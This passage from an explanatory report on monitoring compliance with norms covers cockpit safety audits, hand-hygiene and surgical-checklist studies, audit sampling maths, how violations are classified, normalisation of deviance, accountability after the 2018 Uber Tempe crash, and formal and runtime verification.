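A flag from this kind of monitor is a reason for someone to review the case, but it doesn't prove a violation, since an unusual treatment may be right for an unusual patient. The right threshold depends on whether missed problems or unnecessary checks would do more harm.

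### Tests on people and deployed AI

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these monitors on real people or deployed AI systems. Onnes and colleagues say that properly evaluating the Bayesian approach would first require a well-researched normative model, which they did not have.

The closest recent work is *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), in which AI agents in a shared environment can report one another for violating norms. The agents are told that reporting is optional but is every agent's responsibility, and that a report may get the other agent banned. This is monitoring by participants, though the participants are AI agents rather than people. To determine whether an agent broke a norm, the researchers prompt a model to act as an expert judge of the agent's recent actions. The judge's verdicts serve as the ground truth, so any mistakes in them would also distort the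 assessment of the reports.

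## Measuring whether people follow procedures at work

People often act differently when someone is watching, which is called reactivity or the Hawthorne effect. The monitors in Bulling and colleagues' theory, by contrast, have no effect on what they observe. Airlines and hospitals have measured adherence to procedures for decades, and their results depend heavily on whether the evidence comes from a visible observer, a sensor, a video or a form that staff filled in themselves.

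### Observers in the cockpit

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Its existing line checks, in which an examiner watches a crew, couldn't show this because pilots tend to follow every procedure during a check. Delta and the University of Texas therefore developed a different kind of observation, which became the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) explains that the developers' biggest concern was whether pilots would behave normally in front of an observer.

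A trained observer, usually a pilot from the same airline, sits in the spare cockpit seat on a scheduled flight. The observer writes an account of the flight and records:

- threats, which are complications the crew didn't cause, such as a storm or a late change of runway
- errors, which are departures from procedure or from what the crew intended, and how the crew responded to them
- undesired aircraft states, such as approaching the runway too fast

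Observers don't write down names, dates or flight numbers. A crew can refuse to take part, and the observer then finds another flight. Managers and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the results to discipline a pilot. After more than 2,200 observed flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot who had been disciplined because of a LOSA.

Afterwards, a panel compares the recorded errors with the airline's manuals. According to the US aviation regulator's guidance, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (FAA, 2006), the panel should delete a missed callout, for example, if no written procedure required it. This prevents observers from treating their own habits as norms.

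The promise of confidentiality also prevents an airline from learning which captain skipped a particular check, though it can learn that crews often skip it. A drone unit could use the same method to find out how often crews launch without approval, but it would need other evidence to hold anyone responsible.

### How often crews depart from procedure

*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that about 80% of more than 4,500 LOSA flights had at least one error, with an average of about three per flight. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports an average of 15 departures from procedure per flight, based on 60 flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot and experienced LOSA observer, watched all 60 flights and tried to record even the smallest departure. Much of the difference between the two averages probably comes from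 what the observers chose to record.

Fifteen deviations from procedure can still be a low rate, because a flight involves so many steps. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities. One airline they cite had ten checklists with 197 items in total. Crews in the study averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, which would be 1.6% of 197. The rate falls below 1% only if each item counts as several opportunities for deviation, since a pilot could skip it, use the wrong words or answer without looking.

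A low average can also hide a rule that crews almost never follow. Pilots are generally supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is descending too quickly near the ground. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that 4% of LOSA flights had an unstable approach and that crews abandoned only 3% of those approaches. Crews therefore continued an unstable approach on about 4% of all flights, but on 97% of the flights where the rule applied. The second figure measures adherence to the rule.

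LOSA observers also try to judge whether a deviation from procedure was deliberate. Werfelman reports that 49% of flights had at least one deliberate deviation in an archive of more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell (2024) found a share of 40% in 700 observations at the US military's Air Mobility Command between 2019 and 2023.

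Unless a crew says openly that it is going to break a procedure, observers have to infer intent. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of a flight, observers record the misses as a single deliberate departure. James Klinect, who runs the organisation that collects the data, admits that this method is imperfect. Dismukes and Berman didn't try to separate deliberate departures from accidental ones because they usually couldn't infer intent with confidence.

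These figures all come from flights with an observer in the cockpit, and crews may fly differently when nobody is watching. Dismukes and Berman noticed that the captain was flying on 37 of their 60 flights, although captains and first officers usually take turns. They calculated a 7% probability of an imbalance that large arising by chance, and suggest that some captains may have chosen to fly because they had an observer. Crews don't hide everything, though, since they deliberately break procedures in front of observers on almost half of flights. The LOSA Collaborative, in *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?*, claims only to get "as close to natural performance as possible".

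### Hand hygiene with and without an auditor

Hospitals can measure reactivity more directly, because electronic sensors keep recording after an auditor leaves. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) used eight months of data from two units of a teaching hospital. Sensors recorded every use of soap and hand rub, and a location system tracked the auditors.

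| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| In the same places one week earlier | 1.07 |
| One to five minutes before an auditor arrived | 1.50 |

Use was much lower just before the auditors arrived (last row), so their presence, rather than the chance that they visited at busy times, seems to have caused most of the increase. Use rose in hallways but did not change significantly inside patients' rooms.

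These sensors counted how often staff cleaned their hands, but not how often they should have. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists five moments when hand hygiene is necessary, such as before touching a patient. If staff cleaned their hands at other times to impress an auditor, the counts would rise more than adherence to the WHO list.

A four-year study in a São Paulo intensive care unit, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, used infrared sensors that also detected when hand hygiene was needed. In the first phase, human observers recorded 56.3% adherence and the sensors recorded 51.0%. In the second phase, the observers recorded 64.7% and the sensors 70.6%. With no observer in the room, the sensors recorded 40.3% adherence over 26,421 opportunities.

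The adherence rates measured by people and sensors differed by about five or six percentage points, while adherence in the second phase was 24 to 30 points higher than when nobody was watching. Human counting errors therefore can't explain most of the 24-to-30-point gap. But the sensors also ran all night, so some of the gap might reflect different working conditions.

*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, October 2026) reports a similar comparison from a German intensive care unit. A trained student openly watched staff on ten weekday mornings, and dispensers with Wi-Fi recorded every use over six weeks. The student observed 70% adherence. Staff used the dispensers 24% less on mornings without an observer, so Rahe and colleagues estimate that adherence on those mornings was about 53%.

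The study's averages suggest a larger effect. Staff used the dispensers 3.9 times per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 times on the other mornings, a drop of a third. Reducing the observed 70% adherence by a third gives about 47%. Both estimates assume that adherence falls in proportion to dispenser use.

The increase ended as soon as the student left. Staff had received years of training and feedback, so they presumably knew what to do and did it more often when someone was watching. The observer's identity may matter too. A well-known hygiene specialist had consistently measured 80% to 85% adherence in the same unit, although those measurements came from earlier years.

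A hospital can't correct for reactivity by subtracting a standard amount, because the size of the effect varies. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites earlier comparisons in which the results of open and secret observation differed by 7 to 34 percentage points. Yet according to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, direct observation is still widely regarded as the gold standard because it can cover all five of the WHO's moments for hand hygiene.

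### Surgical checklists in the record and on video

The WHO's Surgical Safety Checklist requires a team to confirm certain facts aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. At one Copenhagen hospital, a nurse ticks off the 28 items of the hospital's version in the electronic record. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared these records with video and audio from 45 gynaecological operations in one of the hospital's operating rooms in 2021.

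The researchers counted an item as complete on video if someone mentioned it aloud at the right stage. On average, the record showed 89% of items complete, but the video showed only 47%. The gap varied greatly between items:

| Item | Complete in the record | Complete on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anaesthesia | 87% | 100% |
| Need for antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Surgical site marked | 64% | 0% |
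| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 100% | 42% |

The percentages for the count leave out operations with no final checklist stage. There were nine such operations according to the video and three according to the record.

Staff may have done a check even when its figure on video is low. They counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to meet the study's definition. They also checked the anaesthesia machine without saying so. The 47% therefore measures how often staff followed a norm about saying things aloud at set times, and the share of safety checks they carried out must be higher. This distinction doesn't apply to team introductions, which can only be done aloud.

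The records also suggest that nurses may have ticked items in blocks instead of one by one. In 31 operations, nurses ticked 12 of the 15 items for the first stage every time. In the other 14, they left most of the items about anaesthesia and equipment blank. The records contain no times that could confirm or rule out ticking in blocks.

Patients and staff had consented to the recording, so reactivity could have made even the video figures too high. Møller and colleagues think this is less likely because the system had been in use for almost a year. Their study covered only one operating room, but *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses another study in which a Belgian surgical team also reported more adherence to the checklist than observers saw.

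Even without video, a hospital could truthfully report very different rates of checklist compliance, depending on how it defines "complete". *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the checklist form in 93% of patients' charts, but staff had filled in every item on only 22%.

Video would catch more of these problems, but *The OR black box in urology* notes that systematic monitoring during operations is still largely absent from routine surgery. It cites one recording system's first-year results, which showed a median of 20 errors per operation. An error in surgical technique isn't necessarily a violation of a procedure, so this figure isn't comparable with the checklist results.

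Watching the recordings also takes time. Møller and colleagues assessed theirs by hand, working in pairs on 30 of the 45 operations. *A knowledge-driven framework for surgical safety check integration* proposes using speech recognition and speaker verification for these checks. Such software could confirm that the surgeon said the patient's name, but operating rooms are noisy and it would miss anything staff did silently.

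### What a weekly audit can detect

Suppose 5% of a drone unit's missions take off without approval, and each week an inspector checks 20 missions chosen at random. If the missions are independent, the chance that all 20 had approval is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The inspector would find no violations in more than a third of weeks. The table shows how the chance of finding a violation depends on the number of missions checked.

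| Missions checked | If 5% violate the norm | If 1% violate the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A single audit that finds no violations in 20 missions is weak evidence that people follow the procedure. Even if 14% of missions lacked approval, the inspector would have about a 5% chance of finding no violations. Four weekly audits cover 80 missions and raise the chance of finding at least one violation to 98% if a steady 5% of missions lack approval.

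The calculation fails if the cases aren't independent. Suppose one crew in twenty never gets approval, all the others always do, and every crew flies equally often. The overall violation rate is still 5%, but an inspector who checks 20 missions by one randomly chosen crew has only a 5% chance of finding a violation. The FAA's guidance therefore recommends observing as many different crews as possible, with at least 50 observations for each fleet. The time of the audit also matters. At the hospital that found complete forms in 22% of charts, operations at night were less likely to have a form at all, which a daytime audit would miss.

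Reactivity and false records also lower the chance of detection. If an inspector's presence prevents half the violations, the rate falls from 5% to 2.5% during the visit, and the chance of finding at least one violation in 20 missions falls to about 40%. The chance is the same if the inspector checks old records and half the violations look normal on paper. Checking past missions at random avoids reactivity, since crews can't change what they have already done, but it makes the audit depend on the records, and even a larger sample can't reveal violations that left no evidence.

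Measuring improvement takes more cases than detecting a single violation. The FAA's guidance describes an imaginary airline where unstable approaches fall from 16% of observed flights to 12% in a repeat audit three years later, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. But if each audit covered 300 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a fall of 9.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.5. The airline would need almost 600 flights in each audit to clearly distinguish a four-point fall from chance.

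### What may apply to people who supervise AI

Pilots are probably the closest comparison because they already supervise automation. Dismukes and Berman recorded 899 departures from procedure, of which 391 were monitoring failures. In the most common failure, a pilot called out "one thousand feet to go" late or not at all as the aircraft approached its assigned altitude. The autopilot still levelled off correctly, so the pilots had little reason to notice. Crews caught only 6% of their monitoring failures, compared with 35% of their departures from primary procedures, such as setting up the aircraft's systems. People who supervise a usually reliable AI system may skip checks for the same reason.

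The gap between records and behaviour is also likely to appear with review software, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" is doing much the same thing as a nurse who ticks a checklist item. The size of the gap could be very different, though, because review software can record when someone opened a file, whereas the Copenhagen record didn't show when staff had completed an item.

It is harder to predict how AI operators would react to being watched. *Updates and future directions* lists ease of compliance as a factor that influences the Hawthorne effect. An audit might therefore make reviewers open more files, which is easy, without helping them recognise a subtle error. Participants in the experiments on reviewing AI output also knew they were in a study, so they may have tried harder than people do in ordinary work.

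Continuous logging may affect people differently from a visiting auditor. The German dispensers recorded staff all the time without identifying them, and staff still cleaned their hands less once the student had left. Review software usually links each action to a named account, which could have a more lasting effect, or operators might get used to it.

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether being observed changes how people supervise AI systems in their normal work, or compared logged reviews with observed ones. To test the effect of observation, a company could add known errors to reviewers' ordinary workload, send a visible auditor in randomly chosen weeks, and compare errors caught and false alarms between weeks with and without the auditor. To check the logs, it could use screen recordings from consenting reviewers to see whether they had read what they approved.

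## Violations, errors, justified departures and who answers for them

An audit can show that 5% of missions took off without approval, but not why. Some officers may have forgotten to sign, some may have given approval by phone, and some crews may not have bothered to ask. All of these are violations, whatever the reason. Safety researchers often keep the word for deliberate departures and call the rest errors. For monitoring, it is clearer to treat "violation" as the verdict and then look for the explanation:

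- An error is an unintended departure. For example, an officer confuses two file numbers and signs the wrong one, so the mission that flies has no approval.
- A workaround is a deliberate departure that gets the ordinary job done when the prescribed way is slow or blocked. If the approval software keeps crashing, an officer might approve missions by phone and fill in the forms on Friday.
- A justified departure is a deliberate one with a reason strong enough to outweigh the norm.
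- A faulty norm is a defect in the rule itself, such as a requirement to get the forecast from a weather station that has closed.

These explanations can overlap. For example, a workaround that everyone uses is often a sign of a faulty norm. Some violations fit none of these explanations, as when a crew skips approval to get home earlier.

### Skipping a check to avoid a collision

Suppose an operator can contact a drone during its flight. Before ordering a descent, the operator must check that the airspace below is clear, which takes 20 seconds. A warning shows that a helicopter will hit the drone in 10 seconds, so the operator skips the check and sends the drone down, and the drone misses the helicopter.

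The operator violated the norm deliberately, but in an emergency, not as a workaround for an ordinary task. The departure was justified if the evidence at the time pointed to a collision, the check would have taken too long and there was no safer option. If the operator could have turned the drone away at the same height, there was no need to descend without checking.

The norm may be sensible for almost every flight and still need an exception. US aviation rules let the pilot in command deviate from the flight rules as far as necessary in an emergency that requires immediate action, but the pilot must send a written report if the regulator asks. If the drone rule had a similar exception, the operator would not have violated it. A monitor should record the skipped check either way, so that someone can find out whether an exception applied.

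Small changes to the facts would change the explanation. If the operator misread the warning and the helicopter was miles away, the departure was deliberate but based on an error. If the operator forgot the check and descended for some other reason, without noticing the helicopter, the departure was an error with a lucky outcome. The command log would look the same in every case, so a monitor would also need the time of the warning, a record of what the display showed and the operator's account to tell them apart.

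### Matching the response to the violation

In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that institutions classify each violation and respond accordingly. They separate unintentional violations from intentional ones, which they call disobedience and divide into four kinds.

| Kind of violation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | An agent doesn't know that a rule applies | A milder response, with education or clearer rules |
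| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | A penalty and an audit of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | A reduced penalty or none |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images of breasts to promote public health | A penalty and a possible review of the rule |
| Trolling | A rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines don't matter | A penalty, but no influence on the rules |

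The framework keeps the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them. Let $B_e$ be the set of norms that someone violated in event $e$, and $P$ the enforcement policy. The institution waives the penalty if

$$B_e \neq \emptyset \ \land\ reason(e) = justification \ \land\ Validated(e) \ \land\ WaiverPermitted(P, e, B_e)$$

A violation can be waived if the person offers a justification, the institution confirms it, and the policy allows a waiver in such cases. The drone operator would probably qualify if the warning was on record. The violation stays in the file, so a unit that waived the same rule every week could notice and reconsider the rule.

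The classification works less well for workarounds. An officer who quietly approves missions by phone acts deliberately and wants no penalty, which looks like direct disobedience. At best, the institution would accept the broken software as a justification and waive the penalty. In either case, it would not review the rule. A review requires civil disobedience, so the officer would have to protest publicly and accept punishment, which few people would do over an administrative form.

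Direct disobedience is also the default when the institution cannot confirm another explanation. A nurse who never noticed skipping a step has no explanation to offer, so the framework would treat the omission as deliberate. Someone with a plausible false story might do better, because to be accepted a reason need only be relevant, fit the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence. A category for unknown causes would avoid punishing people for having no explanation.

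Slavkovik and colleagues present a conceptual design and have not tested it. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave appeals for future work.

### Normalisation of deviance

A departure that becomes a habit is harder to judge than one made in a single emergency. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one such habit in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process normalisation of deviance. A group accepts a small departure, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard by which the group judges the next one.

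The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. Under the original design, the gas should not have damaged the rings at all. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, but calculated that a ring could lose more rubber and still seal, so flights continued. They later accepted worse damage. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

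Vaughan found that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures for accepting known risks, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke safety rules. A monitor that checked only compliance with those procedures would have found little wrong.

A different record might have revealed the danger. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all 24 earlier flights. The rings had shown heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage is

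$$\frac{7}{24} \times \frac{6}{23} \times \frac{5}{22} \times \frac{4}{21} \approx 0.003$$

The discussion before the launch had concentrated on the flights with damage, which hid this pattern.

Critics can reply that such patterns are much easier to see after an accident. NASA had accepted many other known risks, most of which never caused an accident, and an alarm about every one of them would have grounded the shuttle. Anyone who searches old data for a cause will also find some coincidences, so the 0.3% overstates the evidence. But engineers had raised the problem of cold before the launch, so there was already a reason to check temperature.

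Vaughan's account suggests that a monitor should compare each departure with the original standard and record who accepted it and why. The monitor should also record cases where nothing went wrong, because the effect of temperature was visible only when flights with damage were compared with those without.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Other safety researchers argue that departures often keep a system safe. Erik Hollnagel distinguishes work as imagined, which is how managers and procedure writers think people do a job, from work as done. No procedure covers every situation, so people adjust to time pressure, missing equipment and conflicting goals. Hollnagel argues that these adjustments explain both why work usually succeeds and why it sometimes fails.

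Sidney Dekker similarly treats procedures as resources that take skill to apply. People can cause accidents by adapting a procedure badly or by failing to adapt it. In a 2013 review of research on safety rules, Andrew Hale and David Borys contrasted this view with the traditional one, which treats rules as limits on fallible workers. They recommend that organisations draw on both views and keep checking and revising their rules.

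The landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 is good evidence that adapting a procedure can be valuable. Birds had disabled both engines below 3,000 feet, but the checklist for losing both engines assumed an altitude above 20,000 feet, so the crew had time for only about a third of it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit almost immediately, although that step came much later in the checklist. Accident investigators concluded that this improved the outcome by preserving electrical power and the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling. All 155 people on board survived. A program that compared the crew's actions with the checklist would have marked the captain's early step as a departure.

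One successful departure from procedure does not show that departures are usually safe, and the effect of following a procedure can be just as hard to judge. Dekker's example of a failure to adapt is Swissair Flight 111, whose crew found smoke in the cockpit in 1998 and worked through their procedures instead of landing as fast as possible. The aircraft crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators concluded that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had headed straight there. The Challenger engineers did adapt to what they learned from each flight, and this seemed to work until the accident.

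On this account, a monitor should record how people do ordinary work, including the departures that go well, along with the conditions people faced and their reasons. It would need their cooperation, and they are unlikely to be honest if their answers can get them punished.

Vaughan would see a frequent departure mainly as a warning, whereas Hollnagel would first ask what problem it solves. A useful test is whether the departure uses up a safety margin, as flying with damaged O-rings did, or preserves one, as starting the power unit early did. Because people can misjudge this, someone with authority over the rule who does not benefit from the shortcut should review any departure that becomes routine.

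### Why the agent that breaks a norm may not be at fault

Explaining a departure does not determine who should answer for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A debrief after a drone flight meets this definition only if the reviewers can question the people responsible.

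The agent that breaks a norm is not always the actor who should answer for it. A machine such as the drone cannot answer for a violation, and people may break a rule because a superior ordered them to, nobody told them about it or their employer made it impossible to follow. If a manager allows 10 minutes for checks that take 20 and the crew skips them, the manager is at least partly at fault. A forum that can question only the crew may never learn about the time limit.

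In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this kind of accountability, a mechanism, from accountability as a virtue, a good quality in officials or organisations. A company may be open about its safety work even if no forum can demand an explanation, but the public then depends on the company's willingness to be open.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, drove itself on mapped routes, and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents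 and does not assign blame.

Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and not use a phone. Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. The last glance lasted from about six seconds to about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

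Billeaud (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, reports a different explanation from the driver's lawyers, who said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. Either way, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

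The software detected Herzberg earlier but never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classified her as a vehicle, then alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
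| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, recognised an imminent collision and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians to do this.

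Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking after false alarms. The company expected the operator to act during that second, but the software gave no alert until the delay was over. By then, the hardest braking the design permitted could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

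The software followed its design when it did not brake hard, so the fault was in the specification, as it was with the armed drone's 99% confidence requirement.

### Uber's failure to oversee its operators

Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviewers found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy made using a phone while operating a vehicle grounds for dismissal. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received a performance reward.

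About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second person in each vehicle. That person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made this easy enough for the operator to do alone. The change let Uber run more vehicles, but it removed someone who could have noticed Herzberg or told Vasquez to watch the road. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan at the time.

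Normalisation of deviance is a plausible explanation for both the operator's conduct and the company's. Vasquez had looked away for long periods without an accident, and Uber had tested with one operator for months without a fatal accident. There was also a gap between work as imagined and work as done. Uber's procedure relied on a person being able to hover over the controls and watch a mostly reliable machine for up to four and a half hours before a mandatory break. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. That is a reason to change the procedure, but streaming a television show did not make the task safer.

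The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Neither Arizona nor the federal government required Uber to submit a safety plan before testing with an operator on board. Uber voluntarily published one after the crash. Doing so may show accountability as a virtue, but no forum had required the company to justify its testing in advance.

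### The legal outcome

The county prosecutor who reviewed Uber's role found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). The prosecutor's letter cites a thorough review of the evidence but does not explain the conclusion. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor said Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. In fact, Uber had also assigned operators to record events on the tablet, but Vasquez was not using it before the crash.

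### Whether the operator was a moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little control over. The name refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators relied on misleading readings, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room gave them poor information, and managers had ignored earlier problems with clogged filters, but news coverage focused on human error.

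Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. When technicians entered a certain series of commands quickly, the display showed that the machine had delivered no dose, so they repeated the treatment. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form more readily when an accident gets immediate publicity, as the Tempe crash did.

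Vasquez fits the description only if she had limited control over the outcome and received blame that belonged to others. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments were misleading. She could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, and she knew about the phone ban. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether a backup driver can reasonably respond in an instant, but an attentive operator would have had several seconds. Her control was limited mainly because the alert came too late and Uber had done little to help operators stay attentive.

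Elish's description fits the criminal case better than it fits the other responses to the crash. Vasquez was the only person convicted, and soon after the crash Tempe's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. But the NTSB criticised both the company and its software in detail, so the technology did not appear faultless. Arizona also suspended Uber's testing, and Uber reached a settlement with the family. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but the criminal case did not hold Uber or its managers accountable for decisions that also contributed to the death.

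Bovens's definition helps explain the difference. Vasquez appeared before a court that could question, judge and punish her. The NTSB could question Uber and judge its conduct, but not punish it. US law also bars anyone from using an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

### Monitoring managers as well as operators

Monitoring only operators can worsen this imbalance, because most of the evidence will then concern their conduct. Investigators could use the video to count Vasquez's glances, but they could not tell how many spot-checks supervisors had made, because Uber recorded only those that found a violation.

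Acting on the videos earlier might have saved Herzberg's life and spared Vasquez a conviction. Suppose a supervisor had looked at 10 random moments, spread over a trip on which Vasquez looked down 34% of the time. The chance of seeing her look down at least once would have been

$$1 - 0.66^{10} \approx 0.98$$

A single glance could have been innocent, since operators sometimes had to use the tablet, but it would have been a reason to watch more of the video.

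When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each vehicle and installed a new camera system. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. A monitor could also check the supervisor by recording when each report arrived, when the supervisor watched the video and what action followed.

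Correcting the imbalance would also require records of senior managers' decisions, such as who approved the removal of the second operator and what risk assessment they used. A forum outside the company would need access to these records, because managers could otherwise withhold evidence about themselves while releasing evidence about operators. In a drone unit, a forum that sees which crews launched without approval should also see how long officers took to answer the crews' requests and what the commander did about earlier violations.

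## How normative monitoring compares with technical assurance

Uber could have learned from closer monitoring of its operators that Rafaela Vasquez was looking away from the road, but not that the car's software gave no alert until its one-second braking delay was over. Technical assurance, the set of methods that give grounds for confidence in a technical system, is meant to find faults like that before anyone gets hurt. The main methods are testing, formal verification, runtime verification, safety cases and a hazard analysis called STPA.

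### Testing and model checking

A test runs a system under chosen conditions and compares what happens with what should happen. Suppose a unit flies a drone towards the edge of a practice area 100 times, and the drone turns back every time. A drone that failed on 3% of such flights would have only about a 5% chance of turning back all 100 times ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). So the true failure rate is probably below 3%, at least in similar weather and with a similar crew.

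Showing that a system has a much lower failure rate takes far more tests. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite a prediction that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could be confident in its safety statistics. They see simulation and formal verification as ways to reduce field testing.

Model checking, the most automated kind of formal verification, examines a model of the system instead of the system. Engineers describe the system's possible states and the steps between them, and write the property they want in a temporal logic. The model checker then checks whether the property $\varphi$ holds on every run of the model $\mathcal{S}$, which Bollig (2026) writes as $\mathcal{S} \models \varphi$ in *Runtime Verification*. If the property fails on any run, the model checker prints that run as a counterexample.

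A proof of this kind covers every case in the model, which no number of tests can do. But each added component multiplies the number of states, so ten components with four states each have more than a million combinations. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013), in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, add that continuous quantities such as speed are hard to include, and that an inaccurate model can hide real faults or show faults that don't exist. Theorem proving, where an expert guides a program through a mathematical proof, can handle richer models but takes a lot of skilled work.

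Software now does some of the modelling. The tool in *PAT-Agent* (2025) turns a plain-language description into a formal model, runs a model checker on it and uses the counterexamples to repair the model.

### Runtime verification

Runtime verification checks one run of the real system, either as it happens or from a log. It works on systems whose internals are hidden, because the monitor needs only a stream of events. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) explains that a program can build the monitor by translating a formula into a finite-state machine. The machine moves between a fixed set of states as it reads events, and each state has a verdict.

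Let $a$ mean that an officer authorises a mission and $l$ that the drone launches. The norm "no flight without authorisation" then has the same form as the earlier rule about reading a route before approving it:

$$(\neg l\; U\; a) \lor \Box \neg l$$

The machine for this formula has three states:

| State | Next state after an authorisation | Next state after a launch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
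| Waiting | Authorised | Violated | Inconclusive |
| Authorised | Authorised | Authorised | True |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | False |

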